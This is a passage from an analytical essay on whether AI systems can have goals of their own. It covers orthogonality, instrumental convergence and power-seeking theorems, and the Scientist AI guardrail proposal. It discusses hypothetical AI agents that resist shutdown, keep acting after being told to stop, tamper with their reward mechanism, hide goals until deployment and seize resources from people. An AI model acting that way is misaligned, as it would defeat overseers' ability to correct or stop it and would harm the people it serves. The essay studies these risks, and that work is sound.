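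Bakshi also makes a testable prediction, that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both embodied tasks and abstract reasoning within one generation of models. A single release would refute it if the gains on the two kinds of benchmark were within a factor of two of each other and the same model made both without special training for either. AI is better at mathematics than at housework, which fits the prediction. Another possible explanation for this gap is that the internet contains a great deal of text and very few recordings of touch.

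The moderate position still covers several different claims, and the results of 2026 affect them differently.

The claim that a system needs a body to become skilled with physical things stands almost intact. Proving a theorem doesn't show that a system can thread a needle. Simulated practice helps, but Bakshi cites work by Peng and colleagues in which skills learned in varied simulations transferred only imperfectly to real robots. This is a limit on what the system can do by itself, though, not on how well it can think. It matters much less if skilled workers follow the system's instructions through earpieces.

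The argument that intelligence needs a body to learn causes by intervention has lost ground. Bakshi uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: seeing, doing and imagining. An engineer may see that cells from a hot factory fail more often. To find out whether heat is to blame, the engineer has to do something, such as cool the factory. Imagining means asking whether a particular dead cell would have survived if the factory had been cooler. Bakshi notes that children as young as two learn causes by physically trying things. In his view, AI systems as of early 2026 did not truly get beyond the first level.

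The *TasteVal* experiments are hard to reconcile with that, because Claude Opus 5.5 learned from its own interventions more efficiently than the human experts did, without a body. It needed something that responded to its actions according to consistent rules, as Ma and Narayanan had argued.

The theorems and experiments of 2026 provide very little evidence about "understanding of bodily harm", partly because the phrase has at least three meanings. Knowing what injures people is mostly a matter of information, and medical libraries have plenty of it. An obstetrician who has never given birth can know far more about labour than most mothers do. A system that has only read about injuries may still miss things that nobody wrote down, such as how firmly a robot can hold a frail person's wrist. Pressure sensors and careful practice would help with that without requiring the robot to feel pain.

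Bakshi observes that legal concepts such as assault and battery presuppose a subject with a body that others can injure, and he doubts that much of tort and criminal law could apply to an agent without one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence with the penalties that work on people. But a system that can't be physically injured might still recognise an assault on somebody else.

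The remaining meaning is caring about the harm. A vulnerable body clearly doesn't guarantee this, since torturers have bodies and know very well what hurts. But a creature that can suffer may find it easier to care about suffering in others.

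## What it means for a machine to have goals of its own

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can want anything. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, mostly avoids the dispute by looking at behaviour. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour, across many kinds of environments, as if it had them. Behaviour can also show what kind of goal a system has, because a goal that came with the current task should produce different behaviour from one that the system brings to every task.

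### Three grades of goal

An assigned goal lasts only as long as the task it came with. A tester can check for one by blocking the system's obvious route to the goal, seeing whether it finds another, and then changing or cancelling the instruction. A system with an assigned goal switches to the new task if the instruction changes and stops if it is cancelled.

A trained-in goal is one that a system acquires through training and that guides it across tasks. One can test for such a goal by giving the system many unrelated jobs without mentioning the outcome in question, seeing whether it keeps bringing that outcome about, and then asking it to stop. A behavior that disappears on request, such as a chatty tone, was only a default setting, but a system that carries on regardless has a goal of its own.

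Ward points out that an agent may not adopt its reward as its goal, so developers can't infer the goal from the reward alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that behave as intended throughout training and testing and then pursue something else in use. If engineers trained an agent in simulated battery plants where higher output always brought higher profit, the agent could learn to pursue either output or profit. Nobody would notice the difference until a glut made it profitable to close a production line.

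An examined goal is one that the system has reflected on and could revise. Ward bases this idea partly on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that being a person requires having desires about one's own desires. The test is to give the system a good reason to think its goal isn't worth pursuing, without retraining it or ordering it to change, and see whether its behaviour changes and stays changed. The test should also include a bad argument of the same length and eloquence, because a system trained to please people might give up any goal that a user criticised.

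| | Assigned goal | Trained-in goal | Examined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Barely | No | No |
| **Chess engine** | Yes, on the board | No | No |
| **Language-model agent** | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| **Person** | Yes | Yes, from evolution and upbringing | Sometimes |

A thermostat follows the setting on its dial and turns the boiler on if an open window cools the room. But if someone puts a candle under its sensor, the boiler stays off and the room freezes, because the thermostat has only one way of controlling the temperature.

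The chess engine is a harder case. It gets round almost any obstacle on the board, and it plays to win even against a child whose parents want the engine to lose. The engine has no way of receiving the parents' request, so it isn't defying them. If a programmer reverses its scoring rule, the same search will look for ways to lose. The engine also does nothing away from the board, so it doesn't pursue winning across situations.

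Language-model agents easily pass the test for assigned goals. They also refuse some dangerous requests whatever the task and however the user asks, which looks like a goal instilled by training. But Ward notes that irrelevant details in a prompt can make language models change course, which would not be expected if their goals were coherent. As for examined goals, Ward knew of no research that had tested whether an AI system can reflect on its aims and change them.

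People have all three. The same person can run an errand for a neighbour, want to be liked in every job, and give up a career after thinking hard about what it was for.

An agent that sets itself new objectives doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes agentic AI as generating, ranking and modifying its own objectives, and calls this "synthetic teleology". But a purchasing agent that decides to inspect a supplier's accounts before ordering graphite has set itself a new objective that still serves somebody else's goal.

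### What the orthogonality thesis claims

According to the orthogonality thesis, it is possible to combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering without wanting to prevent it. But Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate action, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs.

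He also distinguishes intelligence from a richer sense of rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a mild headache on a Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning how to satisfy it.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend a modest claim about which goals are possible, then rely on a stronger claim about which are likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of some arguments, since developers don't pick goals at random and nobody is trying to build a machine that counts sand. But the modest claim still rules out the idea that a machine will become kind just by becoming clever enough. Developers who want a kind machine have to find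 a way to make it kind, and Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply this would be easy.

### Would an intelligent machine question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for danger depends on an ambiguity. They state the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
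2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through isn't valid.

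In their view, using one meaning of intelligence in both premises doesn't save the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A human brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder why. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess but endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world outside its games.

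The argument is easier to defend than critics suggest. People do sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, but the argument requires only that a superintelligence might not, or that it might revise its goal into one no better for humans. Reflection has to start from values the thinker already has. The orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if reflection reliably led every sufficiently intelligent mind to care about people, but that is a much stronger claim than that minds can change.

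The point about AlphaZero is also less reassuring than it was in 2021. AlphaZero is harmless because it can only make moves in board games. An agent that writes software and negotiates with suppliers can affect much more, even if it never questions whether its goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon worry that superhuman planning would require an understanding of ethics. It probably would, but an agent can understand ethics without acting ethically, just as a con artist understands honesty. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

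Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the assumption that an intelligent agent would keep its final goal forever. The usual reasoning, which he calls the finality argument, is that a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Giving up that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent never gives it up. The assumption leads some people to fear a paperclip machine that can't be persuaded to change its goal, and others to hope for a superintelligent servant that will always want to serve.

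Bostrom allows that an agent would sometimes change its final goal on purpose. For example, if nobody would trade with it otherwise, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. But it would be making this change to serve its old goal.

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent can only understand its goal through its beliefs about the world, so the goal can shift as the agent learns. He borrows a puzzle from Steve Petersen, who asks whether something counts as a paperclip if it has the right shape but there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. An agent with the goal of doubling battery production would similarly have to decide whether to count cells that go straight to the scrapyard, or cells made for a world with no one in it. Its answer could change as it learns more, even if nobody edits its code.

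He also argues that whether an agent considers its goal valid depends on how it understands the world. For example, someone who lives to please a god may abandon that goal after losing their faith.

This is a good reason to doubt that final goals are permanent, but it doesn't show how they would change. The agent might conclude that only useful batteries count, or that a sealed cell in an empty desert is as good as any other. And if goals change as understanding grows, a machine built to serve humanity could come to interpret "serve" in a way that humanity dislikes. Totschnig himself asks how confident people could be that a fully autonomous machine would choose to respect them.

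### A machine that rewrites its own goal

A system that can edit its goal might choose one that is much easier to achieve. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, illustrates this with a sliding puzzle, in which a program has to put eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid. Its score is

score = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n otherwise

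where n is the number of moves so far. If the shortest solution takes two moves, the best possible score is 98. Now let the program change the scoring rule so that every arrangement scores infinity. No sequence of moves can beat that, so the program changes the rule and leaves the tiles alone.

Menezes thinks that every superintelligence designed by humans would eventually do something like this, because it could defeat any protection a human could devise. Evolved systems are different because those that stop trying to persist die out, leaving only those that keep trying. He draws the odd conclusion that protecting a designed system's goal makes the system more dangerous, because it stays active for longer and might start an evolutionary process of its own in that time.

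The weak point in Menezes's argument is the rule it uses to judge the rewrite. A program that rewrites its score and leaves the tiles out of order has failed to solve the puzzle under the original rule. The infinite score exists only under the new rule, and the program has no reason to pursue a score under that rule before adopting it. A program whose goal is to order the tiles should therefore leave the rule alone, which is the finality argument's conclusion, while Menezes's conclusion fits a program whose goal is the score itself.

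Even a system that cares about its reward number might not be harmless. If the reward arrives continually, the system has a reason to protect the source. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite a result that the best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to tamper with the reward mechanism and stay in existence.

### Does a body supply goals?

Animals evolved wants that help keep their bodies alive, and a machine with a body that could fail might acquire similar ones. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed such machines in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They observed that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are.

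Man and Damasio's answer starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. A robot could have a soft, easily damaged body full of sensors, and the job of keeping that body in working order. What happened to it would then be good or bad for the robot itself. They think such a machine might have something equivalent to feelings, which would help it cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

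A body is not enough to give a machine goals. For example, two mining trucks might have identical bodies that can overheat. The first has a warning light and drives until its motor burns out. The second has a control program that treats overheating as something to avoid, so it pulls over. Only the second truck protects its body, because its program connects the body's condition to the truck's behaviour.

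A machine doesn't need a body to have a goal of its own. A trading program, for example, could work to keep its account above zero whatever else its users asked of it, and go on doing so after they told it to stop.

A body can give a machine something to care about that is always present. If a self-driving truck refuses an order to keep driving while its motor overheats, it has a goal of its own, and its owners may find it harder to switch off. Man and Damasio would deliberately give machines a concern for their own survival, which many other people hope machines will never acquire.

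The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that an AI need not want to survive or dominate. In their view, humans have these drives because of natural selection, and intelligence was one more tool for satisfying them, so engineers can build intelligence without the drives.

Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce these drives, but a machine could get them in other ways. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for the effect of its answers on the people who rate them. This training could produce what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed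 behaviour that the designers never specified. A system might also avoid shutdown without any drive to survive, because being switched off would interfere with its goals.

### Superhuman ability without goals

If a system can be intelligent without having goals of its own, developers could try to build a superintelligence that has none. The simplest proposal is an oracle, which only answers questions. Much of the earlier work on oracles assumed that a superintelligence already existed and looked for ways to contain it. That approach is worrying because the system would be more intelligent than the people trying to contain it.

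In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler suggested a less centralised alternative called comprehensive AI services. He pointed out that developing AI consists of many limited tasks, such as writing code and testing models. If AI could do all of these, people could order a new superhuman service whenever they needed one, and no single system would have to be an agent with long-term aims. A battery manufacturer might use one service to design cathodes and another to schedule its trucks. Each service would have an assigned goal, a budget and a deadline, and only the managers would think about the company's total output.

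Someone could still connect these services so that each one's results trigger the next, and give the chain a standing order to increase production. The chain would then be an agent, even though none of its parts was. Drexler claimed that people can get the benefits of superintelligence without building such an agent, not that nobody could build one.

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he launched in June 2025. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

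Scientist AI's training starts by separating facts from claims. An ordinary language model might read that a cobalt-free battery lasts for 5,000 charges and learn to write similar sentences. Scientist AI takes it as a fact that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, and has to give a probability that the claim itself is true. Only things like direct measurements, program results and proofs go into the data as facts themselves. A sentence such as "please don't switch me off" would likewise be evidence about whoever wrote it, not an example to follow.

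A neural network called the Predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. A second component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses that might account for the data, such as that the author works for the company selling the battery. The Predictor estimates the probability of each hypothesis and can use the hypotheses to improve its answer.

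The most important rule is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor can forecast what will happen if somebody acts on its answer, but training doesn't favour versions of it whose answers lead to particular outcomes.

The finished system outputs a probability and can show the hypotheses behind it. It could be wrong if its data were poor or it had too little computing power. Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if its answers don't depend on what it would like to happen.

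As a guardrail, the Predictor would check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent could go ahead, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. Other, partly independent controls would also check the patch in case the Predictor missed something.

The rule for withholding an answer or blocking an action compares the odds of harm with and without it:

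block if ln(odds of harm if the action goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if it does not) > α

Suppose an agent in a battery plant wants to raise the temperature of a drying oven. The Predictor puts the chance of a serious fire at 1% if the agent does this and 0.1% otherwise. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, and their logarithms differ by about 2.3. If α is set at 1, the guardrail blocks the change because 2.3 is greater than α. That setting allows any action that multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 2.7. People still have to choose α and decide which harms to ask about, so the values in the system come from them.

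Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group possible Predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

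Those numbers are only illustrative, and the theorem is reassuring only if the real ones are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors are unlikely to produce. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the Predictor for causing harm. I think the second argument is weaker, because a Predictor has to model deceptive people and machines very well. If predicting a schemer uses some of the same machinery as being one, training could accidentally make dangerous Predictors more common. The theorem allows for such accidents but assumes they are limited.

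LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the proof covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

Scientist AI made more progress in 2026 as a theory and an organisation than as a product. The safety paper came out in the summer. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product, though its immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

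### Why tools might become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems without agency will lose out to systems with it. One reason is that agents are faster, because they don't have to wait for a person to read their advice and act on it. The other is that agents should be better at learning. A system that decides what to read, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem will learn more than one that takes whatever data it gets. Those decisions are actions, so even a very good question-answering system may need an agent inside it.

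The *TasteVal* results support the second reason, since Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts by choosing its experiments well. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system can design experiments from probabilistic predictions, without anyone training an agent by reinforcement learning. A simple program could use the Predictor to estimate which of 50 battery tests would give the most information about a new cathode, and then order that test. Together they form an agent of sorts, but its goal is assigned, and anyone can read it in the program's code.

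Gwern's argument gives good reasons to expect more agency, but not necessarily more machines with goals of their own. However, companies often produce capable agents by rewarding them for results on long tasks, and this training might also give the agents unintended goals, even if the companies wanted only better assistants.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories keep pursuing autonomous agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs. For example, if an agent in a battery company takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends five minutes checking each one, the checking takes 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten people. A competitor that skips the checks saves those ten salaries and places its orders first.

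An automated guardrail would remove most of that cost but add its own. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company might therefore have to pay for two frontier systems to get the work of one. However, Patriquin notes that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and a business that can't insure its agent may be more willing to pay for a guardrail.

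The remaining objection is that an oracle whose goal is accurate prediction has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Suppose it predicts a lithium shortage, and battery manufacturers respond by hoarding lithium, which causes the shortage. If training rewarded the system for being right, it would learn to make more self-fulfilling predictions.

Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and what happens after it makes a forecast can't affect that round of training. Its developers may add the shortage to the data for a later version, but only as one more event to explain. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the feedback, but a manufacturer would presumably prefer a forecast that accounts for competitors having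 read the same report.

A system with no incentive to influence people can still do so through its forecasts. If it predicts a shortage, people may hoard and cause one, but if it predicts normal supplies, they may stay calm and avoid one. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

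The developers would also have to avoid reintroducing the incentive. Their rules forbid choosing between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts prove after release. A company selling forecasts would therefore have to ignore the evidence its customers most like to use when deciding which version to buy.

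## Why almost any goal might call for resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. For example, a superintelligent agent with the seemingly harmless goal of counting the sand on Boracay would want to be sure of its count. It could use better instruments, more computers to check the results, and protection against anyone who might remove sand. An agent that makes batteries could also use computers and protection, although its goal is unrelated.

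The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for this idea in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger, whereas the claim is only about what a good planner would work out. He listed five things that most agents would have reason to want: staying in existence, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, and having better technology and more resources.

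The argument about resources runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has a final goal that concerns the state of the world.
2. Energy, matter and computing power help to achieve almost any such goal.
3. For most of these goals, there is no point at which more resources become useless.
4. The agent is good at planning, so it recognises this and acts on it.
5. Getting more resources costs the agent less than they are worth to it.
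6. So the agent seeks energy, matter and computing power without a set limit.

The second premise relies on very advanced technology, with which an agent could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. The third premise is more surprising, since many goals look small. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use computers built elsewhere to find better plans for it, and could always add another layer of defence. As for the fifth premise, he expects the agent to need far fewer resources for expansion once a spacecraft can copy itself, because the agent would only have to build the first one.

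Bostrom also describes cases where the argument fails. More resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that can't easily gather or use them. An agent that starts late may also find that its rivals have already taken everything. The argument therefore applies best to a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

None of the six steps mentions people. Concluding that an agent will take resources from us requires three further premises: that people own or depend on some of these resources, that the agent is able to take them, and that taking them serves its goals better than buying them, looking elsewhere or going without. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation brought more digits, and turn on them if it expected to calculate more without them.

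In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that other writers tend to treat as one. The first is that resources and other forms of power would be useful to agents with a wide range of goals. The second is that such agents would pursue them. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is much stronger. It holds that the agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with most of what people want, but few people would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and the other customers.

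### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers suspected that people fear that machines will seek power because they imagine them as human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for power-seeking in a mathematical model with no human traits.

The model is a Markov decision process, which resembles a board game for one player. The world is always in one of a limited number of states, and each state carries a reward. The agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the chances of each possible next state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

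Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and the reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by their probability.

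The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, because it would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is how well an agent could expect to do from a given state before its goal was chosen.

Suppose an agent runs a battery plant and can either accept shutdown, which leaves the plant idle forever, or stay on. If it stays on, it spends one step retooling and then chooses whether the plant makes car batteries, grid batteries or phone batteries from then on. The agent's goal is random. Each state has its own reward, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

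After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step. That reward is one random draw, which averages 1/2, so the idle plant has a POWER of 1/2. From the retooling state, the agent can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so that state has a POWER of 3/4.

A very patient agent cares about almost nothing except the final outcome. If its goal is chosen at random, each of the four possible outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of them require the agent to stay on, so it prefers to stay on in three cases out of four. In the remaining quarter of cases, it values the idle plant most and accepts shutdown.

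Impatience weakens the effect. In this example,

probability that staying on is best = 1/2 + γ/4

This is close to 75% for a very patient agent and 62.5% if γ is 0.5. It falls to 50% if γ is 0, because an agent that looks only one step ahead only compares retooling with idleness.

The theorem doesn't require evenly distributed rewards. It concerns the ways any goal's rewards can be shuffled among the outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, 18 of which give the highest reward to an outcome that requires staying on. In general, if the set of lasting outcomes one action leads to includes a copy of the set another action leads to, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller one. The proof for lasting outcomes covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. By the same reasoning, most random goals in the video game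 Pac-Man would favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player is stuck with a single final screen.

This is a real result, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must see the whole state of the world and behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. The theorem also counts every shuffle equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

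An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be best, either. In one of their examples, the route with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the other two-thirds.

Turner later raised a more basic objection to his own framing, similar to Ward's point that an agent may not adopt its reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", strengthening some habits of thought and weakening others. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may learn to recognise and seek out rubbish without ever wanting the reward. If so, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions is poor evidence about what a system trained on one of them will do. Turner has extended the mathematics to many kinds of agent that fall short of optimal, and he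 still thinks it is informative about agents that do choose plans by their outcomes.

Thorstad objects to the counting. Suppose the owners of the battery plant replace the off switch with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent counts a different number of sheep in each state. If Dreamland has 997 states and the working plant still has three outcomes, a patient agent with a random goal would enter Dreamland 99.7% of the time.

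If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But a sensible agent seems more likely to treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, and no better than being switched off. In that case, the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what the agent will do. A defender of the theorem could reply that the working plant's possible outcomes differ in ways goals tend to be about, such as how many batteries exist. That seems true, but it is an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was meant to hold without one.

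Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it isn't luck that they didn't, because people don't get values at random from their upbringing. AI systems don't get them at random from training either. Turner and colleagues would agree that designers try to choose good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage power-seeking. Their disagreement with Thorstad is therefore mostly about how well training works, which the theorem can't settle.

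### What follows from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a value to every way the world might turn out. These values are random and independent of each other. He then asks which options Sia is more likely to choose than if she picked one at random.

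There is no such bias in a single choice between two actions, because a random goal is equally likely to favour either action, even if one comes with a gold mine. Sia doesn't even have a general reason to stay alive, since she may prefer worlds in which she never existed, as a person can.

Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, keep her desires from changing, or give her more choices later. The first bias appears when there are at least three options. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome and the other two are coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. If Sia's values follow a bell curve, the certain outcome is best for about 37% of random goals and each coin toss for about 32%. A coin toss averages two values, and averages are less often extreme, so a coin toss is less likely to be the best option.

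Of Gallow's three biases, only the preservation of desires was on Bostrom's list, and that one is in dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal is not irrational, because it no longer has the goal it is failing to serve. Gallow concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

Gallow's argument is probably weakest in assuming that Sia's values for different worlds are independent, so that she might love a world with a million batteries and hate one with a million and one. The goals a machine is trained to have, or picks up by accident, usually depend on some feature of the world, such as the number of batteries or the amount of money in an account. If similar worlds have similar values, the same lithium mine can help an agent bring about thousands of worlds it values. The bias towards having more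 choices could also lead an agent to seek resources, since money and energy usually widen its choices. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might not keep options open, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid random goals. From premises about an agent's need to persist, it argues that people's ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. Gallow's doubts about how to sample goals therefore don't apply. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behaviour.

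Christian Tarsney wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. For example, an agent might be able to set the chance that battery production doubles anywhere between 40% and 60%, and a bigger budget might widen that range to between 20% and 80%. The agent would want the budget whether it wanted production to double or wanted to prevent that.

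Tarsney proves that if an option widens the agent's range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. If the option only adds some possibilities and removes none, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Such an agent may be willing to give something up or run some risk to get the extra power. Tarsney makes far weaker assumptions about random goals than Gallow does, and doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

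But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that there may then be no general answer to which option gives more power. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two abilities:

| | Rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/3 each | Raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent happy with any outcome but one** | 100% chance of success | 83% chance of success |
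| **An agent happy with only one outcome** | 33% chance of success | 50% chance of success |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its favourite outcome. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is, even with a better definition of power.

The problem mostly disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every lesser kind, so every agent in the model values it at least as highly as any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting close to absolute power, and much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for it and seeking it carries large risks.

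This makes the argument more relevant to superintelligence than to ordinary software, but it also means that much depends on whether the agent has serious rivals. Even absolute power doesn't necessarily leave others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each could choose any topping by suggesting it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as with an agent that wants all the lithium and a country that wants to keep some.

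### Would the agent want resources enough to harm people?

Defenders of the argument usually answer Thorstad's bank-robbery point by saying that a machine may lack the scruples that stop people. It could be misaligned, with goals people would not want it to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so much that nothing could outweigh it.

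In Stuart Russell's best-known example, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad gave this case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused on obvious moral grounds. He argues that such fears come from simple systems with crude goals, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, and that a system trained on most of human writing is much less likely to misunderstand what people want.

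That is a good reply to the idea that a superintelligence would take instructions far too literally. It is less convincing about motives, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question mostly shows what it knows rather than what it would do. Thorstad concludes that neither the informal argument nor the theorem makes dangerous misalignment likely enough to support the case for existential risk, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

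Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point. States seek power, but they don't destroy every rival, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A superintelligence with even a modest concern for people might likewise stop well short of causing human extinction. How much concern would be enough depends on what the agent stands to gain. If it wants as many batteries as possible, a modest concern for people may not stop it from taking all the planet's metal.

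Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. If a hundredth lithium mine would raise the chance of success from 99.98% to 99.99%, it promotes the goal in one sense, but it is not obvious that any agent would go to war over it.

### Conditions that weaken the pull

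Doubling the world's battery production is a satiable goal, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. It seems, then, that developers can avoid the problem by giving machines modest goals.

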